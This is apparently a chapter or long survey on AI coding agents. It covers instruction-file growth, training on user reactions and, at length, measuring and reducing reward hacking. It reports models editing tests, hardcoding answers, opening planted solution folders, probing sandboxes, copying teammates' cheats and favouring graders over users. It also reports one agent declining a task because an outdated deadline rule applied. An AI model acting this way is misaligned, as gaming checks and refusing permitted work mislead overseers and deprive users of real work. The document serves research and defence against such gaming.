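Instruction files written by hand or by agents grow in the same way. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's lifetime. About two-thirds of removals came in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually.

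Chakrabarti argues that people forget why a rule exists, so deleting it feels risky. Testing whether a rule is still needed is hard because rules overlap. If two rules prevent the same failure, removing either one alone looks harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. The median file has 39 instructions, and testing every combination would take 2³⁹ trials, or about 550 billion.

The proposed remedy is to record the reason for each rule in a comment beside it, which the maintainer reads but the working agent doesn't. In a simulation, a model maintained a set of writing instructions for 51 rounds. Without comments, the set ended up 211.3% larger than the reference set. With comments, it ended up 1.4% larger. Each version met 44.0% of the hidden requirements. In the real repositories, 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

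Even a rule with a known reason may no longer be necessary. For *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) spent six weeks recording 118 agent failures in a personal repository of documents and scripts, where every repeatable mistake had to produce a new rule or an automatic check. The rule text grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it to 11,877, but three weeks later it had reached 15,122.

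Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, each three times with the fix and three times without. The agent finished four of the tasks. In three, the failure never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new set of instructions but left the old count in other documents in all three runs without the automatic check. The check prevented this in both runs that reached that point. The agent declined the fifth task because another rule required it to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The replay used old files with the current date, so old deadlines looked urgent.

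This is weak evidence that the fixes were obsolete. Only one of the three harmless removals took away a written rule. In another, a written ban on the mistake remained in both versions, and in the third, the agent never tried to run the command that the fix would have blocked. The original failures also involved different models. Three clean runs are too few to show much, since a failure that occurs half the time has a one-in-eight chance of not appearing in three tries.

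The study still supports regular retesting, because all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test it again. Retest dates suit rules about a model's habits, such as poor time estimates, but not rules about what the owner wants, because double charging is unacceptable whichever model the shop uses. If newer agents always look up the earlier payment, the shop can delete the written reminder, but it should keep the lost-reply test.

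### From replies to training

Training on users' corrections can change the model for everyone, while a rule changes only one team's agent. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. The engineers rarely gave ratings, so a judge model inferred their opinion of each piece of work from their next message. "Revert to the previous colors" counts as negative, and so does an error message from code the assistant has just written. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" counts as positive because the user builds on the result. A new request that doesn't refer to the earlier work is neutral.

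The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence and label a round neutral when in doubt. It labelled 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's full response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Of the negative rounds, 56.6% concerned faulty execution and 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request.

The simplest way to train on these conversations is imitation, which makes every word of the assistant's responses more likely, including the parts users rejected. The team tried giving the rejected parts less weight and measured the average success rate on three versions of SWE-bench:

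| Weight on rejected parts | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary imitation) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

Discarding the rejected parts hurt performance, which the team attributes to the useful material they still contain. An agent may find the right files and run the right tests before making one bad edit. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why giving the rejected parts half weight did worse than giving them none.

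Reweighting can only make the model imitate rejected work less. To push the model away from it, the team adapted KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, not pairs of responses to compare. In span-level KTO, a span is the assistant's whole response to one request. The method first measures how much more likely the span has become since training began:

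r(S) = sum over all tokens in S of [log π(token) − log π₀(token)]

A token is a small piece of text. π is its probability under the model in training, given everything before it, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on the user's reaction:

approved span: loss = −λ₊ × σ(β × (r(S) − z))

rejected span: loss = −λ₋ × σ(−β × (r(S) − z))

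Here z is a running average of r over recent spans, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The λ values weight each kind of span, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Training makes approved spans more likely than the running average and rejected spans less likely. For neutral spans, the model is trained by ordinary imitation.

With β = 0.01, the best value in the team's tests, and λ₋ = 1, a rejected span at the running average has a loss of −0.50. If training lowers its r to 100 below the average, the loss falls to −0.73. Lowering r by another 100 reduces the loss only to −0.88. These diminishing returns keep training from suppressing a few bad spans without limit.

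Span-level KTO beat ordinary imitation on all five benchmarks. Success rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, by 7.8 points on its multilingual version, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark, and it also rose on SWE-bench Pro. On OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow their harness's instructions, the score rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, but simple reweighting did almost as well, at 67.0%. Span-level KTO never imitates rejected work, so the model must benefit from learning what to avoid as well as from the good steps in that work.

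The size of the gain depends on how long training runs. The best model within two passes through the data averaged 47.8% on the three SWE-bench versions. With the same settings but at most one pass, the average was 42.2%, barely above the 41.8% for imitation. Most of these benchmarks grade code with tests, so the results show that users' reactions help a model solve test-graded tasks, but not directly that users were happier with its work.

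### Is the user the most faithful verifier?

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers because the intent is theirs. I find this convincing for things users can see and care about, such as an unwanted colour change, but much less so for a double charge that nobody notices at the time.

Suppose the owner tries the new checkout and writes, "Great, the timeouts are gone." The Qwen judge would label the work positive. When the complaint about the double charge arrives two weeks later in a new conversation, nothing links it to the response that caused it. The judge has a separate field for whether the user's reaction was fair, and its instructions forbid using undeserved praise as a positive example. But it receives a shortened record without the full tool output, so it would probably miss the fault, as the owner did. If the owner had instead moved on without comment, the label would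 be neutral, and the model would be trained to imitate the faulty code.

The same fairness field covers cases where users wrongly blame the assistant. The judge considered 98.9% of users' evaluations reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative labels as unfair. Developers can discard the flagged labels or give them less weight. Both percentages are the judge's own opinion. The team also reports that users objected in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% in successful ones, but the same judge decided which conversations failed.

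Users rarely comment on quality. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google and found that they used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of turns. A model that read the sentiment of their messages found a signal in about 8% (7% negative and 1% positive). Its labels matched human ones in 75% of sampled cases. Nam and colleagues warn that users may be satisfied with a subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one, so they recommend using the signal to find conversations worth examining.

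The Qwen team's figure of 20% negative rounds doesn't contradict Google's 7%, because the two teams measured different things. Nam and colleagues removed pasted error messages because their model mistook them for anger. The Qwen judge counts such errors as negative if the assistant's code caused them, since they are evidence of failure whatever the user's mood. The error messages are probably more useful for training than the user's mood is.

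Users may also reward replies that please them, even when those replies are bad. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that people in general chat logs sometimes praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. They found that training a model to favour praised replies and avoid criticised ones can make it worse. They also tried having a stronger model rewrite criticised replies using what the user had complained about. Training on the rewrites helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Professional engineers probably try to provoke harmful answers less often, but they can still prefer a confident summary to an honest one.

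Training on live reactions adds the risk that the model learns to avoid criticism. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the training system originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

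Cursor's team argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick reveals a problem the team can fix. However, the reward is calculated from the company's record of what users did, and both tricks exploited gaps in that calculation. By monitoring how often the model edited code, the engineers noticed that it was asking too many questions, and they changed the reward.

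## Measuring whether an agent gamed its checks

Cursor's engineers caught one of their model's tricks because they were already tracking how often it edited code. Most developers don't know in advance which trick to look for, so they need a more general way to tell whether an agent did the work or only satisfied the checks. A theorem about rewards shows why a better check can't completely rule out gaming.

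### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. They use the word "policy" for a complete way of behaving, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under each measure. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

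J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose between actions at random. Over this whole set, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward, in which case an agent can't learn anything from it, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case its designer must already have captured the whole goal. The result also holds when considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

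The randomness matters. In the shop example, suppose a model can write three retry modules, and a test suite scores the correct one 1 and the other two 0.

| Module | True value to the shop | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the first payment before retrying | 10 | 1 |
| Never retries | 6 | 0 |
| Always pays again | 0 | 0 |

The tests never rank a worse module above a better one. But a language model samples its output, so it may write different modules on different attempts. If a model writes the correct module 30% of the time and the one that always pays again 70% of the time, its average test reward is 0.3 and its average true value is 3. A model that always writes the module that never retries gets a test reward of 0 but has a true value of 6. The proxy is therefore hackable, because the model whose code usually charges customers twice gets the higher test reward despite its lower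 true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by excluding lists in which the policies differ along only one dimension. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular test suite is such a proxy.

Neither theorem predicts what a training run will do. In the example, further training could raise the share of correct modules from 30% to 100%. Once the share passes 60%, the shop is better off than with a module that never retries, so a step that counts as hacking can lead to a good result. The definition also does not distinguish a tiny loss from a disaster, and it counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well in reality, which training is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues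 say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

This theorem is too weak to support the Qwen team's conclusion that no fixed reward remains effective as a model improves. That conclusion needs evidence about what agents do.

### Four designs

Researchers have collected that evidence in four main ways, and each can miss some gaming and mistake some honest work for it.

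| Design | What it would look for at the shop | Gaming it can miss | Honest work it can count as gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A module that passes the visible tests but fails others for the same requirements | A shortcut that passes both sets | A sincere attempt with a bug |
| Tasks no honest solution can pass | A module that passes a test demanding two charges when the instructions allow one | Gaming that happens only on solvable tasks | A well-meant correction of the faulty test |
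| Planted shortcuts | An agent that opens a folder containing a finished module | Any shortcut nobody planted | Opening the folder during a routine search |
| Reading trajectories in a sealed environment | An agent that searches the computer for somebody else's fix | Copying a fix from memory | A search for files the task really needs |

### Held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a common data format, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system. The agents can run visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests combine the features, for example by joining two tables and grouping the results in one database query. The measure is

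gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenCode with several other models all passed nearly every visible test in most settings, but did much worse on held-out tests. For Claude Code, the average gap between visible and held-out results was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method used to choose which draft to develop further.

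Larger programs had worse gaps. At the 90th percentile, which describes the worst runs rather than typical ones, the gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in code size. The R² was only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation and is a poor predictor of the gap in any single program.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but it also includes failures caused by lack of skill. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so a weak programmer who never cheats would also have a gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps, which fits this explanation. The researchers read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. They also added combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one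 database but rose by 25 points for a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, apparently because the combinations were hard to build.

Another compiler shows more clearly that a gap on SpecBench can arise without any gaming of its visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite, and nobody tuned it on SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues see this as reward hacking against the compiler's original test suite, which contained no invalid programs.

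Some gaps between visible and held-out test scores do come from gaming. On the compiler task, Codex built a lookup table of the expected output for every visible test program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method discarded the real compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. A program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of 0, so a small gap doesn't show that a program works.

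An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, compares the same models at different stages of optimisation. On tasks to speed up code for graphics chips, the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. A fixed lack of skill can't fully explain this growth, because the models were the same throughout. But some tasks may have entered the count only because the agent needed many steps to achieve any visible gain.

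Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, combined held-out tests with other evidence. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, and held back up to 10 tests per problem. They also checked for edits to the test files, had judge models review the solutions, and read every flagged case themselves. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, clear-cut gaming was rare:

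| Agent | Wrote in answers to known tests | Changed the tests | Used a partial method that fits many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used partial methods, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also failed to catch some bad solutions, including three partial ones from Claude Code that passed every test. In other cases, an agent hardcoded answers for a few tests but still failed some of the visible ones, so researchers who examine only passing solutions would miss these attempts.

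### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

If no correct program can pass a task's tests, an agent's lack of ability can't be mistaken for cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by changing tests to contradict the written requirements. In one version, a single test required a wrong answer. In another, the tests required two different answers for the same input. The agents had instructions to put the requirements first, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

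GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer when the tasks came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they came from programming contests. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as making a function return different results on successive calls.

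The prompt's wording had a large effect on how often models gamed the tests. On contest tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flaw it found. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the project tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to hand a faulty task back to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A rate from this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

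Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even when an agent has been told not to touch it. If a coworker found that the shop's test requires two charges per order, they might fix the test and mention it, which would be useful. The benchmark would count that as cheating, along with a deceptive module that charges twice only when it detects the test. The benchmark also can't measure how often agents game tests that they could pass honestly.

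### Planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tempts the agent to cheat on 89 solvable terminal tasks by putting the reference solutions and hidden tests in a folder it can reach. A monitoring program records any access to these files, so nobody has to judge whether it happened. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which applied it to text games.

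Each of five agents attempted the tasks under five prompts. One prompt added nothing to the task, and the other four ranged from a general warning about unintended solutions to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table leaves out one intermediate warning.

| Model | No warning | General warning | "Do not access files with solution or tests" | Folder named and banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
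| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list shortcuts that nobody has discovered. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini opened the files more often with it than without it. In one recorded run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was a hack and decided it was valid problem-solving.

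Roth and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds, since agents may also have used shortcuts that the monitor doesn't cover. That holds only if every recorded access was gaming, which is doubtful in runs without a warning. The paper says a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note reproduced in the paper only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to redo the work without them. The monitor records this the same way as secret copying. The rates under the two explicit bans are easier to interpret, but they show only how agents treat a shortcut that somebody has already identified.

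### Reading trajectories in a sealed environment

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers and observed whether agents looked for them. Gui chose 20 tasks for their difficulty from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had no network access and could read files but not change them, and the project's history ended at the starting point. Eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each attempted every task three times.

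Gui sorted the attempts in the trajectories into three levels of severity:

- **Low:** the agent looks through the project's version history for later changes that might contain the fix.
- **High:** it searches the internal storage of the version-control system for changes that no longer appear in the history.
- **Critical:** it leaves the project and searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox.

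The models made attempts on 18 of the 20 tasks. On the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash each made attempts on nine, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each on six, and GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash each on four. Kimi K2.7 Code had one recorded attempt on these ten tasks, a query about installed packages on a task about a build failure. Claude Opus 4.8's only recorded attempt across all 20 tasks was the same query. Gui regards it as ordinary engineering, since the agent needed to know which packages were installed.

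This design catches failed attempts, which a final score can't show. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the project's stored data. It searched for the fix at all three levels without success, then wrote its own plan.

The method depends on what the reader counts as gaming. Gui counts a routine look at the full history as honest. Gui also accepts reproducing a published fix from memory, because the model already has that knowledge when the task begins. Another reader might disagree about both. The instructions Gui describes don't forbid looking for a published fix, and an engineer would often be right to look for one. Gui did not test any GPT or Qwen models.

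Reading thousands of trajectories would require judge models, which are less reliable on large projects. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as judges on trajectories known to involve cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on project tasks. They missed some cases because the agent had a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

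Sealing the environment also shows how much an agent's score depended on what it could find. Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, passed 91.16% of SWE-bench Multilingual in the standard set-up and 82.03% in a stricter one. This drop of about 9 points would overstate the effect of copying if the stricter set-up also blocked legitimate help.

### Why the rates disagree

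Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two of the other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but gamed the impossible tasks least often.

A model's rate of gaming depends on the benchmark. On an impossible task, gaming is the only way to pass. A strong model can solve most contest problems legitimately, so it gains little by gaming them. When a benchmark contains a planted solution, the model may copy it even if it could solve the task itself, because copying is quicker.

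Results on task difficulty also differ between the designs. Roth and colleagues found more use of the planted files on harder tasks, and Gui's two tasks without any attempts were among the easier ones. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent has to understand the code to make a false answer pass, which is easier when the code is simple. Copying a finished solution takes little understanding, so it is most useful when the task is hard.

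The timing also differs. Half of the first accesses to the planted files came in the first quarter of a run, whereas Gui's agents usually made an honest attempt before searching for a fix. Agents could easily find the planted folder when they first looked around, but Gui's agents had to search for something that wasn't there.

The best design therefore depends on what the developer needs to decide. Held-out tests are suited to checking whether the finished program works. Planted shortcuts are better for checking whether an agent will stay out of files it shouldn't use, and impossible tasks are better for checking whether it will report a bad test.

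### Seeing another agent's shortcut

Most of these measurements come from agents working alone, but the results can change when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The problems came from ImpossibleBench and included one faulty test. Every agent was told not to give test inputs special treatment, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

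In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels that said whether the system had accepted each submission. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which controlled who saw them. With 78 agents in each condition, these shares cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
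|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate without any example seems high, since only 7% of Luna agents working alone had cheated in the first experiment. Another experiment suggests that the cause was a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it.

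Vaid argues that an accepted label works as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Permission doesn't fully explain the copying, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. The record also shows agents code that passes a test every correct solution fails. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

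Agents didn't always copy the cheats they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents where submissions were unlabelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, found a different order among models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. That study tested different models and first induced one agent to cheat, while most of Vaid's experiments planted a cheat in the record and some let it arise by itself. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may rarely copy a cheat because it can't get it to work. That is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, since it identified the faulty test in every case.

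All of Vaid's tasks put honest agents at a disadvantage because correct code could never be accepted. Agents would have less reason to copy a shortcut if the tests were sound. The large effects show what can happen when a shared record rewards bad work, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary software teams.

### Gaming or an ambiguous instruction

Some apparent gaming is a reasonable response to an unclear task. Nine of EvilGenie's 154 problems were ambiguous, for instance because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hardcoded answers to known tests four times on these nine problems, compared with once on the other 145. An agent whose valid answer fails such tests isn't clearly cheating when it supplies the answer they accept.

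Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this idea with a chess experiment that Dean Valentine had designed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent. Its environment contained a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

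Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost them all. In a shorter version, the instructions said "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", and Astra used the engine in one of ten games. With a linked definition that said only "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in three of ten.

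Five games is a small sample, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five about once in 20 tries. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance, and the ten-game tests support the same conclusion. Astra probably didn't treat the original wording as a clear ban. It didn't mention the engine, but that doesn't settle the question, since a model that treated the engine as allowed might also leave it out.

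The experiment still can't show that Astra misunderstood the first instruction. A clearer rule helps a model that was confused, but it can also restrain one that understood the intent and exploited the loose wording. Running the same task with and without an explicit rule only partly separates these causes, because a shortcut the model still takes under the explicit rule is hard to blame on ambiguity, but one it stops taking could have had either cause. On the planted-shortcut tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went from opening the files in 34.5% of runs to 0% once the prompt named the banned folder, so either cause could explain its earlier behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of runs, which is much harder to explain as confusion.

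In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that an agent that needs such precise wording is dangerous anyway, because users have to know before they ask that it will do what they intend. Hoang already knew which behaviour to prevent, and tried 41 versions of the prompt to find a short one that worked. The shop owner who asked for "a retry module" had never heard of lost replies, so could not have ruled out double charges. An agent that causes double charges by following the instruction literally does the same damage as one that breaks a clear rule. But the developer would need to make the first agent better at inferring unstated limits and the second more willing to respect stated ones.

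## Reducing reward hacking during training

Training can make an agent less likely to respect limits, because rewarding a shortcut makes the agent more likely to take it again. The damage may also spread to other tasks. A model rewarded for editing a test file could learn just to edit test files, which matters only in tasks that have them, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which applies to every task.

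### What rewarded shortcuts teach

A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what models believed about their graders. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used this procedure:

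1. Pick a harmless choice in Python code, such as building a list with a compact expression or with a loop.
2. Have a language model write thousands of memos, articles and blog posts from a fictional world in which the grader prefers compact expressions and users prefer loops.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses compact expressions.

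The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate when the grader prefers compact expressions − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over those of users. The documents give the grader and users conflicting preferences because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might act as if users prefer the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run at OpenAI that included no safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew from the early stages to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

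They then replaced the style choice with a moral one. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
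|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% figure could easily conclude that training had improved the model's character.

The o3 run was ordinary training for capability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding gamed work. Two modified models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allow a closer test because they had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in the modified gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

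Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published training stages. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so the missing effect could mean either that Olmo doesn't favour its grader or that the new beliefs didn't take hold.

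### Whether good values protect a model

A developer might try to prevent all this by first teaching the model not to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the idea in November on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They trained it to follow five written rules, including "Never Game an Evaluation", and then trained it further in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

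On programming-contest problems with contradictory tests, training raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned the rules also came to cheat after the same training. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the rules didn't reduce their cheating. But on simple writing tasks with an obvious scoring loophole, these models cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training.

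The character training also made some misbehaviour harder to catch. On tasks from real software projects, monitors flagged a smaller share of cheats by the character-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. In 92% of its harmful answers, a character-trained model first argued that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One character-trained model decided that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because it was a "non-lethal crime".

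The experiment was harsher than normal training because every coding environment could be cheated. It still suggests that a developer can't rely on a model's principles to make up for a faulty reward. How far the harm spreads is less certain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to hack consistently, but wider misbehaviour appeared in only some tests.

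### Removing leaks from the environment

The easiest remedy is to make the shortcut impossible before training begins. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes deleting every change made to a project after the pull request that a task comes from, because later versions may contain the fix. The team also switches off network access for tasks that don't need it. For the shop's retry task, the developer would delete the merged module from the project's history and block the page where the shop published it.

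The team then reviewed what its model did in the cleaned environments during training. An attempt can appear in more than one row.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitted the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaped the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampered with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
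| Tampered with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved material containing the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that cleaning reduced the advantage of the first five behaviours, because attempts that used them passed less often than average. That may be true, but an agent is probably more likely to try a trick when it is stuck on a hard task, which could also explain the low pass rate. If honest work passes a hard task 10% of the time and tampering passes it 40% of the time, tampering falls below the 60% average but still earns four times the reward of honest work on that task. To find out whether a trick increases reward, the team would have to compare attempts at the same task with and without it.

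The last row is the most worrying because the few attempts that retrieved the solution had a pass rate 12 points above average, so training would favour them. Cleaning can't remove everything, because the retry task may need the payment company's online documentation, and an agent with access to that might also find other people's retry modules.

### Monitoring the whole trajectory

Tests check only the finished code, so they can't show whether the agent wrote a module or copied it. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network requests, file access, edits and final patch against a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what might leak and how to respond. The patterns include searching for the original pull request and looking up the identifiers of later changes. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training system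 penalizes individual tokens, which lowers the reward for the shortcut.

The team updates the patterns throughout training:

1. Train the model for a while with the current patterns.
2. Sample its recent trajectories, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
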